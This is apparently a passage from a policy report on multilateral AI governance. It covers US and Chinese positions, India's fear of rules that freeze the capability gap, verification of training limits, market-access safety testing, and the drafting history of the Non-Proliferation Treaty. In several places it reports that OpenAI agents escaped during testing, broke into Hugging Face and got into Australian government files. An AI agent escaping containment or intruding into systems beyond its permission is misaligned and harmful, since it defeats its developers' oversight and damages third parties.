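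An AI convention could follow the same course, with almost all states quickly agreeing on a first text but taking a decade or more to limit anyone's models. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, made roughly this objection in September, saying that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

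### Rules that keep the leaders ahead

India has long argued that governance must not become a way to preserve the gap in capability between countries, as The Tribune explains. Whether a rule has that effect depends on its design.

Suppose the leaders have trained models with 100 times as much computing power as India's best model used. Limiting every country to the leaders' present level would let India catch up by increasing its computing power a hundredfold, whereas the gap would be permanent if only today's leaders could train models at that level. Testing duties can also favour incumbents, even when they apply to everyone. If a full set of safety tests costs $10 million, it adds 1 per cent to the price of a billion-dollar training run and doubles the price of a $10 million one.

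The September signatories tried to address this concern by asking for oversight that does not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and for expertise and evaluation in all regions. But India wants to build AI models, and access to a model's benefits does not by itself give a country the ability to build one.

Two Indian professors, Inder Gopal and D. Manjunath, offer a more concrete remedy in the *Financial Express*. They would exempt any country that signs an agreement and accepts inspection from punitive export controls on chips. They warn that a regime that divides the world into haves and have-nots will fail for the same reason India refused the NPT. Their bargain would give governments a strong reason to let inspectors in. But it would also require the United States to lift its chip controls on China if China signed, and any current American administration seems unlikely to agree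 to that.

So far, the two leaders have shown little interest in writing rules. Trump told reporters after his September meeting with Xi, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." He seems to think shared rules would disadvantage the country in the lead. Gopal and Manjunath suggest that Xi may see regulation as a way to lock in the American lead, much as India suspects both powers of wanting to lock in theirs. China would therefore probably resist a rule that kept the United States in first place, but it would have less reason to resist one that kept all other countries behind the two powers.

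Moving the negotiation to a universal body reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. The IAEA's statute reserves seats on its board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and five states have a veto in the Security Council. To get the United States and China to join, an AI institution would probably have to offer both governments similar privileges.

### Which agreement outlasts a government

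The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and each withdrawal ended the treaty. When North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, the treaty stayed in force for everyone else. Supporters of a multilateral mandate find some encouragement in this difference, since the American-Chinese understandings of 2026 depend on two presidents rather than a treaty.

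However, a treaty can remain in force after the states that pose the danger have left it. If each of the two leading AI powers has a 5 per cent chance of leaving an agreement in any given year, the chance that both are still members after ten years is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. Adding 191 other members does not change that figure unless their presence makes the two powers less likely to leave.

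A universal treaty might be harder to leave than a bilateral deal, because leaving it annoys more countries. But Trump's January order to withdraw from 66 international organisations at once suggests that the prospect of annoying many countries did not deter him.

One advantage of a universal agreement is that it can continue after a member leaves, so a later government can rejoin. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in November 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021, and left again in January 2026. Biden needed only a letter and a 30-day wait to rejoin because the other members had kept the agreement running. If the agreement had been a two-party treaty that collapsed when the United States left, he would have had to negotiate a new one.

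### Several demands under one name

Governments that say AI needs multilateral rules can mean different things. Reporter.gr reports that Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability". The phrase recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018 and which sets banking standards without a treaty. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries. Such coalitions would exclude China, and possibly some of the governments that signed alongside Canada in September.

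The European Union appears divided. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, but only eight of the 27 member governments signed at the launch. The EU also needs a UN mandate less than most, because it already has a binding AI law.

Britain did not sign the text and offered itself as a mediator. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly that he wanted the country to be an "honest broker" between the United States and China. Gopal and Manjunath report that he also wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree "a single set of global principles and standards". A mediator may have reason not to sign a text that both sides have avoided, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain "noticeably absent".

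Britain has something to offer. It persuaded the United States and China to sign the same declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. In April 2026, according to Gopal and Manjunath, its AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model. The G20 also includes most of the important countries missing from the September appeal, such as India, Japan and South Korea. But it works by consensus and enforces nothing, and Norway, Finland and Singapore are not members.

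China calls for governance through the UN while pursuing two other tracks. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that states should form "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also criticised "exclusive small circles" that help a few major powers "monopolise technological advantages". The Irish Times read this as aimed at Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. China nevertheless has its own channel with the United States, which includes no other state.

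China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it presents as a way to share AI with developing countries. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in July 2025 in Shanghai, where the organisation would probably be based. According to The Tribune, India has stayed out because it and China distrust each other. India has instead joined Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group, while it waits to see which rules emerge.

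None of this has yet required Beijing to give up much. In a framework that works by consensus, China could block any rule it disliked. It would have a founder's influence in the Shanghai organisation, and the channel with Washington requires no reports.

| Government | September appeal, at launch | Paris declaration, November | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Finland | Signed | Signed | An institution to set standards and support verification |
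| Canada | Signed | Signed | A "technological stability" body and coalitions of like-minded states |
| Singapore | Signed | Did not sign | To explore a UN framework convention |
| European Union | Commission president signed | Did not sign | Common standards alongside its own law |
| France | Did not sign | Signed | Security Council attention and commitments from companies |
| Britain | Did not sign | Took part, did not sign | G20 principles, with Britain as broker |
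| India | Did not sign | Did not sign | Rules that do not freeze the capability gap |
| China | Did not sign | Did not sign | A consensus-based UN framework, and its own organisation |
| United States | Did not sign | Took part, did not sign | No global governance |

### What the UN's two AI bodies may do

The General Assembly already has two bodies for AI, both created by resolution in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish an annual report, which the resolution requires to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". They can also issue shorter briefs.

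The panel cannot enter a laboratory, demand a company's data or declare a model unsafe to release. Its remit also excludes military uses, so it could not examine the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting.

The panel has used what freedom it has. According to a UN timeline, it warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In September it published a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. After that, Guterres could only encourage experts from the frontier laboratories to engage with the panel, because the companies decide what to tell it.

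The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. The first two are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The co-chairs write a summary of the discussion. Governments can use the meeting to find out where they agree, but it has no authority to adopt binding rules.

The Trump administration opposed even this. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Without American support, the majority could expand the panel's work but could not give it access to American laboratories.

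The AI panel may be most useful if it publishes workable definitions of a serious incident and a dangerous level of capability. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it has no power over any state, but the climate panel's first report, in 1990, gave negotiators an agreed account of the science two years before the climate convention. Other governments could use the AI panel's definitions to judge whatever Washington and Beijing agree. The panel is also one of the few places where India could help shape those definitions.

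### A body without the two powers

The usual reply to the charge of "duopoly" is that an institution without the United States and China would govern only the frontier laboratories, if any, in its member states. Reporter.gr cites analysts who expect a global standards body to have little effect without American and Chinese support, and notes that the countries pressing hardest for safeguards mostly use AI rather than build it.

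The reply is largely right about the governments that signed in September. Canada has Cohere and Germany has Black Forest Labs, but neither company's models rank among the most capable. British membership would add more because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its American parent company pays for its computing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) fairly describes such countries as unable to match the United States or China alone, but able together to keep some choice over the technology they use.

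France tried to get around the problem by approaching the companies directly. At a meeting that Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Google, Meta and the Chinese government did not sign. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, they also intend to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and improve early warnings.

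Three large American companies thus accepted commitments that their own government has not signed, although Bessent took part in the meeting. This weakens the claim that nobody can influence the frontier laboratories without Washington. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company that abandons them breaks no law. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

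Only six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined the discussion without signing. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, in effect declining a common one.

### Making safety tests the price of market access

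States without frontier laboratories can still set conditions on access to their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose commentary PYMNTS summarises, want middle powers to do this jointly by requiring companies that sell there to accept safety testing before release and independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. Together these countries produce roughly 30 per cent of the world's output, about as much as the United States.

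The EU already does part of this. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company trained it. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, and it can restrict a model's sale. Gopal and Manjunath describe the act as stalled, which is fair for the rules on high-risk uses that the EU has postponed. The duties on the largest models still apply, but the developers do most of the testing themselves.

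The legal scholar Anu Bradford has explained when one market's rules spread to others. Two of her conditions are that companies want the market too much to leave it, and that following one standard everywhere costs them less than following two. Safety tests fit the second condition well, because a laboratory that has tested a model for Europe can use the same results everywhere else.

Companies facing regulation have sometimes complied and sometimes kept their products out of the market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, then restored it four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. In July 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Companies will probably accept a test that delays them by a few weeks, but they may leave a market rather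 than take one that requires them to change the model.

Conditions on sale also come too late for some of the dangers that prompted the September appeal. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped while the company was testing them. A rule about what Brazilians or Germans may buy doesn't apply to a system that a company runs only on its own premises. It also doesn't stop people from downloading an open Chinese model that nobody is selling.

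The proposal also depends on countries that have not acted together so far. Of the five countries LaForge and Orr name individually, only South Africa signed the September appeal at its launch. LaForge and Orr hope for a joint agenda by the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. Any coalition that forms by then should expect retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A government that depends on those chips would have to weigh the value of a safety test against the risk of losing access to them.

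## The case against any shared authority over AI

The Trump administration opposes an international regulator for AI and is wary of sharing control with China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised the speech. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Trump took the same position at the General Assembly on 22 September, and Kratsios repeated it in the Security Council the next day.

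On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump said that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He therefore accepts that someone has to manage the risks, but doesn't want an international body to do it.

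The speeches mix several arguments that have different targets. The appeal to voters is an argument against an international body. The American lead and the difficulty of checking Chinese promises are mainly arguments against a deal with Beijing. The complaint that rules slow useful work applies to regulation of any kind, including American regulation.

### Who answers to voters

Kratsios told the UN Security Council that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," and he advised other governments to do the same for their own people (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* has the fullest extracts). Voters can remove a government that regulates badly, but not the staff of a global regulator.

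American voters may get stricter AI rules than Kratsios had in mind. Democrats, who won Congress in November, plan bills on independent testing of leading models and on companies' liability for harm, according to Reuters, as cited in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Senators from both parties were already negotiating a bill to let the government block the release of unsafe models.

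Voters can have some say over an international body. The United States can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators voting agree, and the Senate can attach conditions. But once a treaty is in force, voters who dislike a particular decision by the body's staff can do little short of persuading their government to leave.

Elections also do little for people harmed by another country's companies. Australians could not vote on how American officials supervised the OpenAI agent that got into their government's files. According to Freedom Bunker, the US Commerce Department issued an order in June to cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Foreign users could not vote on that order either. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone.

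Governments that face no serious elections also argue for national control. Russia's deputy UN representative told the Council that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. He appealed only to sovereignty, which the rule on third states already protects.

Kratsios recommended "sovereign infrastructure" to the Council. Three months earlier, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, had attacked the UN for encouraging national AI systems. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026) called it backward for every country to rebuild technology that already exists elsewhere. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reconciles the two positions by defining sovereignty as owning and using the best technology,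 and it offers American components. A country that accepts the offer can decide how to use its equipment but depends on Washington for further supplies.

### What the leader would give up

After meeting Xi in September, Trump said he did not want to work more closely with China on AI because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to The Irish Times. In June, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sacks told CBS News in September that if American companies paused, the Chinese "will race ahead" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

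Whether the United States would lose its lead under a rule depends on which countries the rule slows. Suppose China is seven and a half months behind, the middle of Sacks's range, and both countries are progressing at the same speed. If only the United States halves its pace, China catches up in 15 months. If both stop at today's American level, China catches up in seven and a half. If both halve their pace, China stays just as far behind in capability and needs 15 months, instead of seven and a half, to reach today's American level.

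The argument that the United States would lose its lead is therefore strong against a unilateral American pause and fairly strong against a fixed ceiling for everyone. It is weak against an equal slowdown, which would double the lead measured in time. An American official could still object that China would cheat, but that objection is about whether compliance can be verified.

Sacks has not always put protecting the lead above everything else. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, points out that Sacks wanted Nvidia to be free to sell Chinese companies all but its latest generation of chips. The argument for such sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Anyone who accepts this argument is already willing to give up some of the lead for that dependence, and could in principle give up some for safety too.

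### "We don't have trust and we can't verify"

When Ronald Reagan signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987, he quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Sacks told Fox News in September 2026 that the United States could do neither with China on AI. He argued that, unlike in the Soviet case, the United States could not find out whether China was keeping its commitments, and that it would be foolish to "just hand the whole ball game to China" (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026)).

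The Soviet record on arms control is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union could check missile limits partly because they chose limits that were possible to check. The 1972 strategic arms agreement restricted missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. In the same year, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no provision for inspections, and then secretly built up an enormous germ weapons programme.

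AI resembles both cases. A finished model can be copied onto a few disks, and a change to its software leaves no trace that a satellite could photograph, which supports Sacks's argument. But training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can look for. Whether "we can't verify" is true therefore depends on what China promises. It is probably true of a promise never to use AI in planning a cyberattack, but much more doubtful for a limit on the largest training runs.

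The administration also doesn't apply Sacks's standard consistently. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen included no means of verification. Either the administration thinks a promise can be worth having even if no one can verify it, or it doesn't consider the understanding much of a promise.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, told senators in 1988 that it was effective if it exposed a serious breach early enough for the United States to respond and deny the other side any benefit. By that test, whether an AI agreement could be verified effectively depends on how long cheating would stay hidden. If both countries promised to halve their pace and China secretly carried on at full speed, the American lead would shrink by half a month for each month of cheating. The United States would have lost six weeks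 of its lead after three months, and all of a seven-and-a-half-month lead after 15.

Sacks's claim is therefore empirical. He may be right, but the two governments have announced no test that would show how long a forbidden training run could go undetected.

### The cost of slower work

Kratsios told the Council that the United States would pursue "permissionless innovation", which roughly means that companies may build and release products without first asking an official. In New Delhi he had warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control". Trump told the General Assembly that people who once predicted death from global warming now said AI would kill everyone, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*.

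Delaying the release of an AI system can cause deaths, for example if the system would have helped find a treatment for a disease. But a national regulator can cause such delays too, and the bill under negotiation in the US Senate would let officials stop a release. Anyone who opposes shared authority on this ground needs to show that international rules would cause more delay than national ones.

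One good reason to oppose shared authority over AI is that treaties are slow to write and harder to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. A treaty that defined a dangerous level of AI capability in 2026 could be out of date well before enough states had ratified it. Negotiators would have to leave that threshold to a technical body that could revise it quickly, and Kratsios objects to that sort of delegated power.

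Common rules can also save time. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, states accept each other's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly if the certificates meet international minimum standards, so an airline doesn't need to have its planes approved again in every country it flies to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned of incompatible systems if technical standards split, according to dpa-AFX. A company that sells in dozens of countries might well prefer a single test to a separate one in each country.

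### Why a warning transfers no authority

The United States agreed to an incident channel with China two days after Trump rejected any "globalist scheme". The two decisions are compatible because a government that warns a rival about an accident gives it information, but no power to inspect a laboratory, block a release or rule that someone broke an agreement. A duty to warn would still leave those decisions to each government, although neither could choose to stay silent.

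Officials made this distinction before the summit. In June, Helberg said he saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, and that American officials were talking to allies about joint responses to security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, said on 20 September that Trump and Xi might agree on narrow guardrails, including human oversight of military command, but that Washington could not "put a throttle on our innovators" (Yeni Safak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*).

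The administration accepts common commitments in groups it leads. On 15 November it signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure with nine partners in Pax Silica, including India, Singapore and the United Kingdom, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

Kratsios worries that dialogue will "drift towards global governance". This does happen, as when the climate talks led to the Kyoto Protocol. But the United States stayed out of the protocol, so it faced political pressure, which is a real drawback, and no legal duty.

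Trump's later remark about "joint guardrails" is harder to reconcile with rejecting shared authority. He may have meant parallel promises that each government enforces at home, which would give up no American authority. But if Chinese officials would have a say in whether an American company had kept to the guardrails, he was proposing the joint oversight that his advisers reject. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, by China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump called for cooperation on the technology, but the article describes no mechanism for it.

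### Why China won't slow down

Sacks said in September that China had "already rejected" slowing the most advanced AI. The Chinese statements that the Associated Press collected that week only partly support his claim. They responded to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wanted the world to slow down with Chinese cooperation while the United States kept denying China the best American chips. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Both objected to Amodei's terms, but neither offered to slow down on different ones.

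A pace of AI development that seems fair to either China or the United States will tend to seem like a defeat to the other. Beijing has reason to be suspicious of an equal slowdown, because it would double the time China needs to reach today's American level, and chip controls would lengthen it further. A fixed ceiling would suit China better, but American officials would have to give up the lead they want to protect.

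Chinese leaders take the risks seriously. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that people could use American models to attack China's critical infrastructure. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing conference that there was "a growing need" for cooperation. China also doesn't share the American objection to international bodies. In July it launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, according to the Associated Press.

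Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, said that before serious talks can happen, the United States must show that safety rules bind its own companies just as effectively. An American law on testing would partly meet that condition. The national regulation that Kratsios offers as the alternative to shared rules may therefore be a step towards them.

### A lead does not stop harm at the border

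Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, told the Security Council that it faced a threat that "none can contain alone" (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). The accidents of 2026 support part of his claim. OpenAI, a leading American laboratory, had built and was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the American lead was a source of the danger. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, said his company had used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

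An American lead in AI delays criminal misuse but does not prevent it. If Chinese developers are six to nine months behind and release their models openly, criminals anywhere can download something close to today's best American system in less than a year. The lead is valuable if American banks and hospitals use that time to fix their software.

Opponents of shared authority can reasonably argue that accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusion in Australia make a stronger case for regulating American laboratories than for sharing authority over them. OpenAI is an American company, and American law could have required better containment without help from Beijing or the UN. But American law is much less useful against an agent that escapes from a laboratory in Hangzhou, or an open model that someone adapts in a third country. To deal with those dangers, the United States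 needs action from governments that Americans don't elect.

### What would change minds

Sacks's claim that "we can't verify" is the easiest to test. The United States and Britain trust each other, so one could hide a large training run while inspectors from the other searched for it under the restrictions China would probably demand. If the inspectors found it within weeks, the claim would be wrong, at least for large runs. If they missed it for a year, supporters of a deal to limit training would have to admit that the deal rested on trust.

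The argument that sharing control would give up the American lead would weaken if China caught up anyway. It would also weaken if a serious accident in China damaged American systems and earlier warning or common safety rules would plausibly have prevented it. Supporters of shared rules would have reason to reconsider if China used the incident channel mainly to learn about American models, or refused an equal slowdown even after the United States had placed binding limits on its own companies and eased its chip controls.

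The new Congress may provide some evidence on accountability. If it passes a testing law and American agents stop intruding into other countries' computers, foreign governments will have less reason to demand a say in how Washington supervises its laboratories. If the bills fail and the intrusions continue, it will be hard to convince Australians that American voters are dealing with the problem.

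## Whether other states accept rules that two powers wrote: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

India suspects that the leading AI powers would write rules to preserve their lead. It suspected the same of the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s, when the two asked other countries to renounce nuclear weapons while building more of their own. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still hasn't joined it. About 190 states have, so the treaty is the fullest test of whether other governments will accept rules that two rivals wrote.

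The two powers presented their first joint draft in August 1967 and opened the treaty for signature in July 1968. In those ten months, other governments won several changes, some of them important, without altering the central ban.

### Two permanent chairmen

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva had two permanent co-chairmen, one American and one Soviet. Members took turns presiding over meetings, but the co-chairmen steered the work and eventually wrote the treaty drafts. Two of the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons took no part. France left its seat empty, and China was not a member.

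Delegates disagreed about how well this worked. According to a record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Egypt's delegate said in 1966 that the committee's mix of nuclear and non-nuclear, aligned and non-aligned countries "guarantees our success". Brazil's delegate, Azeredo da Silveira, was less satisfied in mid-1967. Members had agreed to the co-chairmen's request for a six-week recess so that the "super-Powers" could settle on a draft. More than three months later there was still no draft, and he told the committee that "we are not yet negotiating" a treaty.

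The committee took no votes, so its other members could not force a change on the co-chairmen. Much of their influence came from the next stage, when the draft had to go to the UN General Assembly and the two powers would need the support of many governments that had not been in Geneva.

### The Assembly's five principles

The Assembly had set its conditions in November 1965, before the two powers agreed on a text. Resolution 2028, which the committee's eight non-aligned members drafted, passed with no votes against. It called for a treaty without loopholes, with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The treaty was also to be a step towards disarmament, above all nuclear disarmament. It was to include workable provisions to make it effective and leave groups of states free to keep nuclear weapons out of their regions.

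In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), Mohamed Shaker, a former member of Egypt's delegation in Geneva, traces almost every article of the final text to one of these principles. But the principles only specified which subjects to cover, not how much would be enough on each. They called for an "acceptable" balance without specifying who had to accept it.

Delegates did not even agree on what "proliferation" meant. India used it for any increase in nuclear weapons, including new American and Soviet ones. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (1967), Canada's delegate, E. L. M. Burns, reviewed the General Assembly's earlier resolutions and concluded that it meant only an increase in the number of countries that had nuclear weapons. He argued that if five people have smallpox, doctors should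 not wait until the five are cured to vaccinate everyone else. His analogy leaves out that the nuclear powers were still adding to their arsenals, which India counted as proliferation.

### What the two powers settled alone

In August and September 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted rival drafts of the treaty. They disagreed mainly about West Germany. The United States wanted to leave room for a multilateral force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews of mixed nationality. West Germans would have helped handle the weapons but could not have fired any on their own. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to rule out this arrangement.

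American and Soviet officials resolved the dispute in private talks in 1966. Their text forbade nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone. That ruled out the fleet, which the United States had largely given up by then. The text did not mention the weapons that the United States stored in allied countries and kept under its own control. In January 1967 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, assured West Germany's ambassador that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. American officials preferred not to flaunt this reading to the Soviets, according to *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified American documents.

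Other governments learned about the bargain in pieces. On 27 March 1967, the Indian government told parliament that neither power had formally given it a text, though both had informally described the likely contents (Parliament of India, 1967). When the committee saw a draft five months later, the two powers had already settled Articles I and II, which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons, and nobody managed to change either article after that.

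### From the first draft to the final text

The two delegations submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967 and again on 18 January 1968, then a joint draft on 11 March 1968. The General Assembly's debate that spring led to a last round of changes. A 1968 United Nations index that matches articles across the drafts lists no counterpart in the August text for Articles V, VI and VII.

| Article of the final treaty | Draft of August 1967 | Final text of 1968 |
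|---|---|---|
| I and II: transfer and acquisition | Nuclear powers may not transfer the weapons, and others may not acquire them | Unchanged |
| III: inspection | Blank | The IAEA inspects peaceful nuclear work in non-nuclear states |
| IV: nuclear energy | The treaty does not affect the right to peaceful use | The same right, with duties to exchange technology and to help developing areas |
| V: peaceful nuclear explosions | A declaration in the preamble | A promise to provide the benefits cheaply and without discrimination |
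| VI: disarmament | Intentions in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith |
| VII: nuclear-free zones | A mention in the preamble | The right to create them, in an article |
| VIII: amendment and review | Amendments can bind states that have not ratified them; one review after five years | Amendments bind only states that ratify them; reviews can recur every five years |
| IX: membership | Nuclear-weapon states are those that tested a device before 1967 | Unchanged; the treaty needs 40 ratifications besides those of its three sponsors |
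| X: duration and withdrawal | Unlimited, with a right to withdraw | 25 years, after which the parties decide on an extension; the same right to withdraw |
| XI: languages and deposit | Formal provisions | Formal provisions |

The United States and the Soviet Union left Article III blank in their August 1967 drafts of the treaty because they were still arguing about who should inspect nuclear plants in Western Europe.

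### What other governments won

Mexico had more influence on the text than any other non-nuclear state. In September 1967 its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed an article on nuclear disarmament. He accepted that the nuclear powers could not promise to conclude future agreements, but said they could promise to negotiate in good faith. He conceded that the duty would be "imperfect", because it carried no sanction. Burns doubted that such a duty was worth more than a declaration of intent, but he would not oppose it if the co-chairmen agreed.

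The January 1968 draft contained such an article in weaker words. According to the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1968), Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, said the co-chairmen had dropped the promise to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance", the undertaking to arrive at agreements, and any mention of a ban on all nuclear tests. Myrdal granted that governments could hardly bind themselves to reach agreements. She asked for two small additions, the phrase "at an early date" and the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". Both are in the final Article VI, and the preamble gained a Swedish paragraph on ending nuclear tests.

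Mexico tried again in May, asking for negotiations on halting the "manufacture and perfection" of nuclear weapons, but Article VI did not change. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department considered the proposal impractical and thought that verifying a halt would mean "standing guard over every weapon".

In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use peaceful nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. Experts advising the UN Secretary-General told delegates in 1967 that a device for digging was no different from a bomb, so the August draft forbade non-nuclear states to make either. The draft offered those states the benefits of peaceful explosions only in its preamble, and Mexico wanted a firm commitment in an article. Article V provides one and excludes research costs from the price. But governments never set up the international body that the article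 calls for, and neither power ever carried out such an explosion for a non-nuclear state.

Governments made some of their gains on nuclear energy only after the talks had left Geneva. In February 1968 Nigeria asked that the treaty oblige states to facilitate the exchange of nuclear information, since the draft gave them only a right to take part in it. Italy asked for an express right to acquire nuclear material and equipment. Foster rejected both requests on 13 March, saying the draft already met the two countries' main concerns, according to the *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Eighth Meeting* (1968). In New York two months later, Mexico proposed changes to the same article. The State Department tried to resist, then gave way. The final Article IV contains a duty to facilitate exchange, and it covers equipment and materials as well as information. Italy's point about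 acquiring nuclear material went into the non-binding preamble of the UN General Assembly resolution that endorsed the treaty.

The two powers thus conceded in New York some of what they had refused in Geneva, because in New York they needed votes. The concession carried a risk. In a study for the State Department in May 1968, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty. It could develop peaceful technology until it was close to a bomb, then withdraw and build one.

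The two powers gave up almost nothing by accepting other changes. Latin American countries had agreed in February 1967 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons, and Mexico got the protection for such treaties moved from the preamble into Article VII. Romania objected that under the August draft a state might have to accept amendments it disagreed with, and the final text lets each state decide for itself. The final text also met Britain's request that the review conference examine the aims in the preamble as well as the articles, and Sweden and Romania's request that reviews recur.

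The limit on duration was a larger concession. The United States wanted a treaty without an end date, but its allies Italy and West Germany did not, so Washington settled for 25 years. That gave the non-nuclear states one chance to seriously threaten to let the treaty lapse. In 1995 they used it to obtain a stronger review process and a promise of a test ban treaty by 1996, then agreed to make the NPT permanent.

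### What the two powers refused

The two powers made concessions on benefits, procedure and time, but kept the rules on who could have nuclear weapons and where they could put them. Romania wanted the Security Council to make sure that countries hosting foreign bases did not gain access to nuclear weapons through those bases. The American delegation answered that the treaty did not cover arrangements inside alliances, and that trying to cover them would reopen the argument that had held up the talks for years.

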